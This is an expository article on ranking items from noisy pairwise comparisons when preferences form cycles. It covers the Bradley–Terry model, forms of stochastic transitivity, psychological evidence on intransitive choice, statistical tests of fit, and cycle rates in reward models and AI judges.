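# Ranking from noisy pairwise comparisons when choices are intransitive

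## Pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model and transitivity

Ranking from pairwise comparisons is the statistical problem of ordering a set of items using only choices between two of them at a time. The items may be chess players, wines, films or chatbot answers. The choices are noisy because the same person may choose differently on another day, and two people may disagree. The usual methods assume that each item has a single underlying score and that the item with the higher score wins more often. But people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and noise does not explain all of these cycles. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

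Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people hold one ranking and that the circumstances of each comparison distort it, producing these cycles. Under that assumption, an estimator should recover the ranking despite the cycles. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, warn that cycles need not come from error and may be part of the preferences themselves, in which case an estimator that recovers only a single ranking discards part of what people want.

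### Why people compare two items at a time

Asking people for a complete ranking works only with short lists. Jiang and colleagues cite an argument that most people can rank only five to nine alternatives at once. Ratings work for longer lists but depend on an arbitrary scale, so one person's four stars may be another's three. Comparing two items at a time avoids both problems, and it is the only kind of data a tennis tournament produces.

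Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference between scoring and comparing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They ran seven experiments with 100 people in each, and randomly assigned each person to a scoring or comparing version of the same questions. In one task, the scoring group estimated the distance between two cities, while the comparing group said which of two pairs of cities lay further apart. To compare the groups' error rates, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. For distances, the converted scores were wrong 46% of the time, little better than guessing, while the direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%.

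Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, though for advertising taglines, where "error" could only mean disagreement between people, the rates were close, at 29% for comparison and 31% for scoring. Comparison was also quicker in all seven, but this is weaker evidence because each comparison covered two questions, so the comparing group had fewer answers to give. But a comparison yields a single bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry much more. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparing gives better estimates only when the noise in the comparisons is low enough.

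### Counts, probabilities and log-odds

For two items i and j, let n(i, j) be the number of times they were compared, y(i, j) the number of times i won, and p(i, j) the probability that i wins a comparison with j. Without ties, p(i, j) + p(j, i) = 1. Comparisons are usually assumed to be independent, so y(i, j) follows a binomial distribution with n(i, j) trials, and the observed fraction of wins, y(i, j)/n(i, j), estimates p(i, j). Most real datasets have no comparisons for some pairs. A thousand items, for example, form 499,500 pairs, and few studies can cover them all.

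Much of the theory is simpler on another scale. The log-odds matrix has the entries

L(i, j) = log [ p(i, j) / p(j, i) ].

An even contest has log-odds of 0, and a positive entry means i is the favourite. Swapping i and j flips the sign. The logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts log-odds back into probabilities, so log-odds of 1, 3 and 6 become 0.731, 0.953 and 0.998.

### The Bradley–Terry model

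The Bradley–Terry model gives each item one positive strength π(i) and sets

p(i, j) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three times out of four. Ernst Zermelo worked the model out for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Writing s(i) for the logarithm of π(i) turns the ratio into a difference:

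L(i, j) = s(i) − s(j), or equivalently p(i, j) = σ(s(i) − s(j)).

These s(i) are the scores. Adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability, so only the differences between scores have meaning. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published an older model that uses the normal cumulative distribution function in place of σ. In practice the two fits usually differ very little.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The logarithm of that probability is, apart from a constant,

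ℓ(s) = Σ y(i, j) log σ(s(i) − s(j)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. This function is concave, so a search that climbs uphill cannot get stuck on a false peak. Setting its derivative with respect to s(i) to zero gives a condition with a plain meaning:

Σ y(i, j) = Σ n(i, j) σ(s(i) − s(j)), with both sums over the opponents j.

The left side is the number of comparisons i won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the model. Maximum likelihood chooses scores that make the two equal for every item. If the number of comparisons between each pair is fixed, the fitted scores therefore depend only on the items' total wins.

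If an item has never lost, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score can grow without limit. Hamilton and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten some item in the first.

### Scores built from features

In its plain form the model has one free score per item and can predict nothing about an item that nobody has compared. A common extension uses a feature vector, a list of measured properties known in advance. For shoes, Bower and Balzano suggest cost, width and the quality of the material. If x(i) is the feature vector of item i and w is a list of weights, one per feature, then the score is the weighted sum

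s(i) = w₁x₁(i) + w₂x₂(i) + … + w_d x_d(i).

The log-odds of a comparison become the weighted sum of the differences between the two feature vectors. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression, with one row per comparison and the feature differences as predictors. The model has d unknowns regardless of the number of items, and it can score a new shoe once its features have been measured. The features must vary independently enough for their weights to be estimated separately. If the more expensive shoe in every pair is also wider by an amount proportional to the price difference, no number of comparisons can separate the effect of price from that of width.

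Giving each item its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for the others, brings back the plain model. In both versions, each item has one score, whatever its opponent. With features, this means that a person considers all the features and weighs them the same way in every comparison.

### Three forms of stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Noisy choices need a version for probabilities, and there are three in common use. Suppose that i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time. Then

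- weak stochastic transitivity requires p(i, k) to be at least ½;
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(i, k) to be at least the smaller of p(i, j) and p(j, k);
- strong stochastic transitivity requires p(i, k) to be at least the larger of the two.

If i beats j with probability 0.8 and j beats k with probability 0.7, weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity require that i beat k with probability at least 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively. Each condition implies the weaker ones. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that the weak condition holds exactly when the rule "i ranks at least as high as j if it wins at least half the time" produces a consistent order, with ties allowed. Here, "intransitive" means violating the weak condition. The typical violation is a cycle, a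 sequence of items in which each beats the next, and the last beats the first, more than half the time.

People's choices can violate the strong form and still follow a clear order. Bower and Balzano cite an example from experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, who asked people which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons, B beat C in 67%, and A beat C in 70%. The strong form requires A to beat C every time. The moderate form requires A to beat C in at least 67% of comparisons, which it did, and the order A, B, C matches the majority choice in every pair.

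The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong form. If p(i, j) and p(j, k) are both at least ½, then s(i) − s(j) and s(j) − s(k) are both zero or more, so their sum, s(i) − s(k), is at least as large as either. Since σ is increasing, p(i, k) is at least as large as both p(i, j) and p(j, k). The same argument applies to Thurstone's model and any other in which the probability rises with the difference between two scores.

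The converse fails. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) describes four cars, numbered in decreasing order of both comfort and fuel economy. Buyers always take the more economical car if it goes at least ten kilometres further on a litre, and otherwise choose by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so in any model of score differences s(1) − s(2) must exceed s(3) − s(4). It follows that s(1) − s(3) must exceed s(2) − s(4), so car 1 should beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it is so much more economical. No single score per car gives the right probabilities, even though the order is obvious and the strong form of transitivity holds.

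### The triangle sum

Bradley–Terry asks for more than an inequality. In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, the odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. The model multiplies them, which fixes p(i, k) at 0.903, neither more nor less. In log-odds, going round any triangle of items gives

L(i, j) + L(j, k) + L(k, i) = 0,

because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An equivalent statement is that three independent comparisons are as likely to produce the cycle "i beats j, j beats k, k beats i" as the same cycle in reverse.

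Conversely, if the table covers every pair and all triangle sums are zero, then scores exist. Taking any item r as a reference, we can set s(i) = L(i, r). The triangle formed by i, j and r then gives L(i, j) = L(i, r) − L(j, r) = s(i) − s(j). Jiang and colleagues compare this to currency markets, where a single price for every good exists only if nobody can profit by trading round a triangle. They warn that in an incomplete table, every triangle in the data may sum to zero while a longer loop, of six items in their example, does not.

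A triangle sum can be non-zero without a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with log-odds of 1, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Bradley–Terry cannot fit these probabilities exactly, but the order is still clearly A, B, C.

### The Borda score and a cyclic example

The Borda score, named after the Borda count voting rule, gives each item a single number even when no score model fits. For item i, it is the probability of beating an opponent drawn at random from the other items, which is the average of p(i, j) over all j other than i. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked item does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so Borda scores never contradict the order. They can contradict it under the weaker forms of transitivity. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.99. Even the moderate form holds,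 and A is more likely than not to beat each opponent, but A's Borda score is 0.51 and B's is 0.74.

Now take three items where A beats B with probability 0.953, B beats C with probability 0.998 and C beats A with probability 0.731. The log-odds matrix is:

| Log-odds of row beating column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1 | −6 | 0 |

These choices violate the weak form, since A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but A beats C only 27% of the time. The triangle sum is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two results would imply log-odds of 9 for A against C, a near certainty, but the true value is −1. If a person makes each comparison once, independently, the three answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A about 69% of the time, and the reverse cycle about three times in 100,000. The Borda scores are 0.611 for A, 0.522 for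 B and 0.367 for C. Ranking by these scores gives the order A, B, C, although C usually beats A.

### Comparisons as training data for AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces a hand-written measure of success with people's comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. They fitted a neural network to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the network's predicted reward, summed over a clip, as the clip's score. A second network then learned to act in ways that earned a high predicted reward. With language models, the items are two responses to the same prompt, and the network that scores them is called a reward model. Its training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the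 score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as still the most common kind of reward model. The team behind the chat system described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which is in production, trained one model that scores each response alone and another that reads both responses together, and used the first to guide reinforcement learning. Scoring each response alone assumes that a preference depends on the quality of each item and not on any interaction between the two, an assumption that *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) spells out for images. Lambert lists possible intransitivity among the ways real preferences depart from the theory. If people's choices run in a cycle, the reward model must still put the responses in some order, and further training then favours whichever response it scores highest.

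## Where intransitive comparisons come from and how to tell them from noise

Cycles in comparison data have three main sources. People answer partly at random, and random answers sometimes form a cycle. A dataset may combine answers from people who each have a consistent order but disagree with one another. One person may also judge different pairs by different features, for example by comparing two flats on rent and another two on location. Repeating each comparison many times removes cycles due to chance, but not those due to disagreement or changing features.

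### Sampling noise

Someone who has no preference among three items and tosses a coin for each comparison will produce a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles. Ten items form 120 groups of three, so coin tosses would produce an average of 30 three-item cycles.

People who have a consistent order of preference also produce cycles by mistake. Suppose the order is A, B, C and each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" requires a mistake only on A and C, so its probability is e(1 − e)². The reverse cycle requires mistakes on the other two pairs and a correct answer on A and C, so its probability is e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e), which is 9% if one answer in ten is wrong and never more than 25%.

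*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) uses this 25% as the highest rate of cycles that random errors can produce when the underlying preferences are transitive. The limit holds under moderate stochastic transitivity but not under the weak form alone. For example, someone who always picks A over B and B over C, but tosses a coin between A and C, will form a cycle half the time.

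A low number of cycles also proves little, since deciding each pair among three alternatives by coin toss gives a consistent order three times out of four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) showed that several random ways of choosing among three alternatives give transitive answers with fairly high probability. They concluded that a small number of cycles does not show that people hold a fixed order and occasionally slip.

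Counting cycles is also a poor way to measure how far someone's choices are from an order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with a single exception. Reversing that one choice would restore a perfect order, but the number of cycles depends on which choice it is. If 0 beats 2, there is one cycle, through 1. If 0 beats 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between.

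### Pooling people who disagree

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks three items A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If we draw one of these people at random for each comparison, each of these results has probability 2/3 and log-odds of 0.69, so the triangle sum is 2.08. This is known in voting theory as Condorcet's paradox. Nobody has made a mistake, so asking the same three people more times will not remove the cycle.

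There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. A consistent order can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", and it must agree with at least one. Averaging over any number of people therefore gives

1 ≤ p(A, B) + p(B, C) + p(C, A) ≤ 2.

These two bounds are the triangle inequalities. In Condorcet's example, the three probabilities add up to exactly the upper bound. In the running example, they are 0.953, 0.998 and 0.731, which add up to 2.68. This exceeds the upper bound, so no mixture of people with consistent orders could have produced them. At least 68% of the people in the mixture would need to have the cyclic preferences themselves.

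Pooling comparisons from people who rank the options differently can produce cycles that are not in any one person's preferences. These cycles are not distortions either, because there is no common ranking to recover. The same problem arises when developers train a reward model on labels from many raters.

### Different features for different pairs

The best-known evidence that one person can have cyclic preferences comes from psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper, *Intransitivity of Preferences*. His main experiment used five gambles whose chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring gambles have almost the same chance of winning, so a person may ignore the difference and choose the larger prize, preferring the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on. But the chances of winning the first and last gambles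 differ too much to ignore, so the person may choose the last over the first, which completes a cycle.

Tversky showed each participant all ten pairs 20 times, with decoy questions in between, and required a choice every time. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it in most trials, and used weak stochastic transitivity as his test of transitive preferences. He concluded that some people violated it systematically. But he had picked his eight participants from 18 people because their answers in a preliminary session already leaned towards the predicted pattern, so the experiment is weak evidence of how common such cycles are.

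Tversky's explanation depends on people comparing the items feature by feature. Someone who first works out a value for each gamble and then compares the values can form a cycle only by mistake. *Risky decision making*, a later paper on gambles, makes the same distinction and lists Tversky's model among several that may violate transitivity. If the person wants the best gamble by some fixed standard, ignoring a small difference in the chances is a shortcut that distorts the ranking.

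But sometimes a person should choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna describe a fund manager who rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. B pays $3 million for certain. C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. The payouts are independent, so A earns more than B with probability 2/3, B earns more than C with probability 2/3, and C earns more than A with probability 5/9. A broker who wants to beat one rival should choose A against B, B against C and C against A. Following any single ranking would lower the broker's chance of winning at least one of these three contests. Giving each portfolio a single score can't capture these choices, because a portfolio's value depends on its opponent.

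### The dispute over Tversky's evidence

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that Tversky was wrong to treat a violation of weak stochastic transitivity as a violation of transitive preference, because one person may hold different orders at different times. In their example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, which is beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and across from the coffee shop on Fridays. Her order is consistent on any given day, but combining the three days' orders produces a cycle, just as combining three voters' orders does in Condorcet's paradox.

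In their mixture model, a person has a probability distribution over all possible orders of the items, draws an order from it for each comparison, and chooses accordingly. The probability of choosing x over y is then the total probability of the orders that put x above y. Any such mixture must satisfy the triangle inequalities, for the reason given above. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* notes that, with up to five items, if every triple satisfies the inequalities, then some mixture of orders reproduces all the probabilities. The study found that the choices of people with this damage varied but were still consistent with transitive preferences.

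The triangle inequalities can fail even when the majority choices are transitive. Suppose a second adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity holds, with the order A, B, C. But any order that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B. Each of those has probability 0.1, so a mixture of orders can put C above A at most 20% of the time. This adviser picks C over A 30% of the time, so no mixture of orders can explain the choices, although one can explain those of the adviser whose majority choices form a cycle.

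With three items, the triangle inequalities allow two thirds of all possible combinations of the three probabilities, and weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters. The mixture model is therefore stricter in this sense, even though it permits cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's data and to data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals, some of them designed to produce intransitive choices. They found violations no more often than the 5% expected by chance at the test's significance level. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by the same three researchers, recommends that psychologists abandon weak stochastic transitivity as a model of an individual's transitive preferences.

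Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data in 1985 and found it compatible with transitivity, according to *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality* (Singh and Davidov, 2024). With 20 trials per pair, the observed share of choices has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the true probability is near one half, so the less preferred option can easily win a majority of the trials.

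Passing the triangle test is weak evidence that someone's preferences are transitive. A person with a stable cycle in which each item beats the next 65% of the time would pass, since the probabilities add up to 1.95. So would a person who holds the cycle A, B, C half the time and its reverse the other half, because all three probabilities would be one half even though this person never has a consistent order. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) criticised the approach, and Butler and Pogrebna credit Birnbaum with showing that intransitive preferences can satisfy the inequalities. They also cite an experiment by Müller-Trede and colleagues in which people with transitive preferences violated the inequalities.

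The mixture model also assumes that a person draws from the same distribution of orders whichever pair they are comparing. If the pair affects which order comes to mind, the limit of 2 no longer holds. Suppose people always think of price when they compare A and B, comfort when they compare B and C, and durability when they compare C and A. Each feature gives a consistent order, but the three choices can form a cycle every time. The difference between a person with several orders and a person with cyclic preferences therefore depends on whether the choice of order is independent of the pair.

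Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same people if they use different criteria for intransitivity. In the brain study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher and colleagues devised an index to identify intransitive people. In a commentary on the study, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued that the index had no basis in a model of choice, and reclassified the participants with the mixture model and with weak stochastic transitivity.

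Regenwetter and colleagues show that people may be perfectly consistent at each moment, but not that they hold one ranking over time. The adviser in the story has no overall favourite place, and fitting a single score to each place would give all three the same score. To predict her choice, one would need to know the day of the week.

### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna thought that earlier experiments had found few cycles because nobody knew which gambles to test. They designed eleven sets of three lotteries, starting from the mathematics of the portfolio example, and gave them to 100 undergraduates at the University of Warwick. Each student made all three choices in every set, then made them again after a distracting task.

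One set of three lotteries produced far more cycles than the others. Lottery X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and £5 otherwise. In this set, 59% of the students gave cyclic answers in the first round and 60% in the second. Both rates exceed the most that random errors can produce, which is 25% under moderate stochastic transitivity and 50% under the weak form.

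In the experiment, 26% of the students gave the same cycle in both rounds, which is also above the limit for the mixture model. The most cyclic mixture is Condorcet's, in which three independent draws give the cycle in one direction with probability (2/3)³, or 29.6%, and the reverse cycle with probability 1/27, for a total of one third. If the draws are also independent between rounds, a person who chooses according to the mixture model would give the same cycle in both rounds at most 8.9% of the time.

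The students' most common pattern was Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. This cycle runs opposite to the one in the portfolio example, so these students were not simply choosing the lottery more likely to pay more. Butler and Pogrebna link the pattern to a known effect in which people's choices between a safer bet and a riskier bet with a large prize disagree with the values they put on the two bets.

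Cycles were less common in the other ten sets. In a control set of standard lotteries, the rates were 8% and 4%. In the other nine, between 11% and 35% of students gave cyclic answers in a round, and between 5% and 17% gave the same cycle twice. With 100 students, most of these repeat rates are too close to 8.9% to rule out a mixture of transitive orders. Small changes to the prizes also had large effects. A set with prizes of £15 or £5, £10 for certain, and £30 or £3 closely resembles the one with 59% and 60%, but its rates were 27% and 15%. The experiment gives good evidence that many people have repeatable cycles over some lotteries, but not that such cycles are common among lotteries in general.

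Butler and Pogrebna added a check that does not rely on counting cycles. If people draw a transitive order and pick the top item, they choose X from all three lotteries only when X is above both Y and Z. The probability of choosing X from the three therefore cannot exceed the smaller of p(X, Y) and p(X, Z), and the same holds for Y and Z. Since the three choice probabilities add up to one, their limits must add up to at least one. This condition gives the triangle inequalities again, so the extra information comes from asking people to choose from all three and comparing those choices with the pairwise ones. Butler and Pogrebna report systematic inconsistencies between the two.

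### Testing whether scores can fit the data

The psychological tests check whether one person's choices could come from transitive orders, but anyone fitting scores to a large dataset needs to know whether the score model itself holds. Kendall and Smith proposed the classical method in 1940. It counts the triangles in which the majority choices form a cycle, but ignores the size of each majority and so loses much of the information.

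Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests that keep it. They work mainly with comparisons that have a size as well as a winner, such as the points margin in a basketball game. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the expected margin between any two items is the difference between their scores. This is the same as saying that the expected margins round every triangle add up to zero. The procedure fits the scores by least squares and then adds up the squared errors:

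R = Σ n(i, j) [ d(i, j) − (m(i) − m(j)) ]²,

where d(i, j) is the average observed margin, m(i) is the fitted score of item i, and the sum runs over the pairs that were compared. If the scores are right, only noise remains, and R should be small. Singh and Davidov derive its distribution under the null hypothesis, so a researcher can simulate how large R would be by chance and reject the model if the observed value lies in the top 5%.

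One simulation had 30 items, ten comparisons of each pair, and cyclic preferences in two triangles. The Kendall–Smith count detected the cycles 7.8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. A version of the count that used the size of the margins detected them 49.6% of the time, and R detected them 81.8% of the time. R does better because every pair contributes to the fitted scores, which makes the estimate of each expected margin much more precise.

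They then applied the test to nine seasons of National Basketball Association games, with 30 teams in each season. It rejected the score model every time, with a p-value of 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in the other eight seasons. But the teams in cycles kept changing, so knowing one season's cycles is of little help in predicting the next season's. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for a team that had not been.

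For comparisons that record only a winner, Singh and Davidov suggest replacing the average margin with the fraction of wins, and the difference in scores with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(s(i) − s(j)). Their early experiments were encouraging, but they do not consider this version fully satisfactory because it does not account for the answers being binary.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test the Bradley–Terry model directly, using a random walk. A walker on item i picks another item j at random and moves there if j wins a comparison with i. In the long run, the walker spends a share π(i) of the time on item i. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these shares are proportional to the items' strengths, and the walker goes from i to j exactly as often as from j to i. If the model fails, the walker moves between some pair of items more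 often in one direction than in the other. In the running example, the walker goes from A to C 4.7 times as often as from C to A, and keeps circling from A to C to B and back to A.

The condition for a single pair is

(π(i) + π(j)) p(j, i) = π(j).

The test estimates the squared difference between the two sides, adds it up over all pairs and rejects the model if the total is too large. If j beats i in z of k comparisons, Makur and Singh estimate the square of the true probability that j wins as z(z − 1) / (k(k − 1)), which is correct on average. Squaring the observed fraction of wins, z/k, would give an overestimate on average, because noise makes squares larger on average. The formula needs at least two comparisons, so the statistic leaves out any pair with only one.

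In a minimax analysis, which judges a test by its worst-case performance, Makur and Singh prove that their test can detect an average departure from the Bradley–Terry model of order 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k is the number of comparisons of each pair. With k fixed at two, going from 100 items to 400 halves the smallest departure the test can detect. When the data cover every pair, no other test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The result assumes that no probability is too close to 0 or 1 and that the compared pairs connect the items well.

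### What limits the tests on sparse data

Both tests need the comparisons to form loops. If the compared pairs form a chain or a tree, scores can match every average exactly, and R is zero however cyclic the preferences are. For R to detect anything, the data must include all three sides of some triangle whose expected margins do not add up to zero. Language model datasets with only two responses to each prompt contain no such triangles, so they cannot show whether people's preferences over responses are cyclic.

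Telling intransitivity from noise also requires repeated comparisons of the same pair. If people compare each pair only once, a surprising result may be either noise or a real departure from the scores. To estimate the noise without repeated comparisons, Singh and Davidov assume that only a small group of suspect items may depart from the score model and that the rest follow it. In simulations with six suspect items among 30 to 200, their test found the cycles between 42% and 55% of the time when half the pairs had a comparison, and between 31% and 43% of the time when a third did. In practice, researchers seldom know which items to suspect, and Singh and Davidov say that finding them may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

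Rare cycles are hard to detect even in large datasets. Singh and Davidov show that, with a fixed number of comparisons per pair, their general test cannot detect cyclic preferences if the number of cyclic triangles grows more slowly than the number of items. The random errors on all the other pairs obscure the effect of these triangles on the test's total.

Makur and Singh's test doesn't require comparing every pair. If the pairs are chosen at random, about kn log n comparisons are enough, whereas a complete table needs on the order of kn². The smaller number matches what other researchers have shown to be enough for estimating the scores. But the test needs at least two answers for each chosen pair, so it can't be used if a fixed number of comparisons is spread over as many pairs as possible, with one answer each.

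### Lack of fit is not yet intransitivity

Rejecting the score model does not show that the preferences are intransitive, because a triangle sum can be non-zero without a cycle. For the second adviser in the meeting-place story, the sum is 2.20 + 2.20 − 0.85 = 3.55. With enough data, a test would reject the Bradley–Terry model, but his majority choices still follow the order A, B, C. Singh and Davidov make the same point about their own test. Cycles appear only when the cyclic part of the preferences is large enough to outweigh the transitive part.

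The model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the items. Makur and Singh give the example of home advantage in sport, where the same two teams have different chances of winning depending on where they play. A model with one score per team cannot represent this, even if everyone agrees which team is better.

To show that a particular cycle is real, we need evidence that each of its three links has a win probability above one half. If people compare each pair 20 times, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires at least 15 wins on each link. In the running example, A would almost always reach 15 wins against B, and so would B against C. But C beats A with probability 0.731, so it would reach 15 wins only about half the time. Because all three links must pass the test, 20 comparisons per pair are too few to detect even this very strong cycle reliably.

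### Cycle rates among AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare responses, for both training and evaluation. Several researchers have measured how often these judges contradict themselves. For *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested three AI judges on a sample of the data. GPT-4o gave cyclic preferences in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3%.

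These figures are not directly comparable with the 25% for coin tosses, because Jahan and colleagues look for cases where the judge picks A over B and B over C, and then check the remaining pair. If the judge picks B over both A and C, they class the case as untestable. With those cases excluded, a judge tossing coins would complete a cycle half the time, far more often than any of the three judges did.

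Random variation probably explains only a small part of the cycles, because Jahan and colleagues used the models' least random setting, asked each question three times and took the majority answer. A more likely cause is that the judges respond to things other than answer quality. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, agreement with human preferences fell by 2.0 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-flash and 1.7 for Llama-4-Scout, but rose by 0.5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the least affected by order and also had the fewest cycles, though three models are too few to establish a connection.

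There is no human rate to compare with these numbers. Jahan and colleagues do not report one, and most of their data could not be used to calculate it. The largest source in their collection consists of preferences inferred from the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. A comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Since each comment has a single score, these preferences cannot form a cycle, even if the voters' own comparisons of the pairs would have. The rates from the lottery experiment, between 4% and 60%, come from people choosing between sums of money and are weak evidence of how people compare long answers.

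Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how often two versions of Llama 3 gave intransitive answers when comparing responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of model responses. They varied the order of presentation to reduce its effect. The smaller model gave intransitive answers in 10.8% of cases and the larger in 7.6%. When the models had to judge only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. A single criterion leaves less room for different features to decide different pairs, but some cycles remained.

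Their main experiment gives a more direct reason to suspect distortion. They took responses that a judge had rejected and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. In direct comparisons, the four judges in this experiment changed their preference about 35% of the time. When the same judges scored each response separately, the preference implied by the scores changed only about 9% of the time. Direct comparison seems to draw attention to whatever differs between two responses, even differences that have no bearing on quality. In another test, the judges evaluated responses that followed the instructions equally well. They gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

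Separate scores cannot form cycles, which makes them more consistent but not a better record of what people want. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues described earlier, people often made more errors when scoring than when comparing. The case for treating cycles as distortions is stronger for AI judges, since an assertive tone should not decide which response followed its instructions better. All five models in these measurements of cycles date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates may differ for current judges. But the effect of side-by-side comparison appeared in both small and large models, so greater size alone may not remove it.

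## What a Bradley–Terry fit returns when the data contain cycles

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to cyclic comparisons returns an ordinary ranking with no sign of the cycle. The scores stay finite as long as no group of items wins every comparison with the rest, and items in a cycle always meet this condition because each has lost to another. The order depends on how many comparisons each item won and how often people compared each pair.

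### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Maximum likelihood makes each item's predicted total of wins equal its observed total, but its predicted results against particular opponents can differ from the observed ones.

Hamilton and colleagues show that reversing a cycle leaves the fitted scores unchanged. If k beats l, l beats m and m beats k, each item has one win and one loss, and this is still true when all three results are reversed. They also give an argument from 1963 for the converse, that if the win totals contain all the information in the data about the items' strengths, the model must be Bradley–Terry. Giving the same scores whichever way a cycle runs is therefore a defining property of the model.

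### Equal counts give the Borda order

Suppose people compare every pair equally often. If i has a higher fitted score than k, then i has a better predicted chance than k against every other opponent, and a better than even chance against k. So i's predicted number of wins is higher, and since predicted and observed totals are equal, i also won more comparisons. The fitted order is therefore the order of total wins, which is the Borda order.

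*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result for balanced schedules, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proves it for reward models in the limit of unlimited data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applies it to labels that depend on something the model cannot observe, such as who gave them.

In the running example, the expected wins from one comparison of each pair are 1.22 for A, 1.04 for B and 0.73 for C, so the fitted order is A, B, C. The fitted log-odds are 0.24 for A against B and 0.43 for B against C. The fit therefore predicts that A beats B 56% of the time, B beats C 61% of the time and A beats C 66% of the time. The true figures are 95%, 99.8% and 27%, so the fit turns two near-certain preferences into weak ones and reverses the third.

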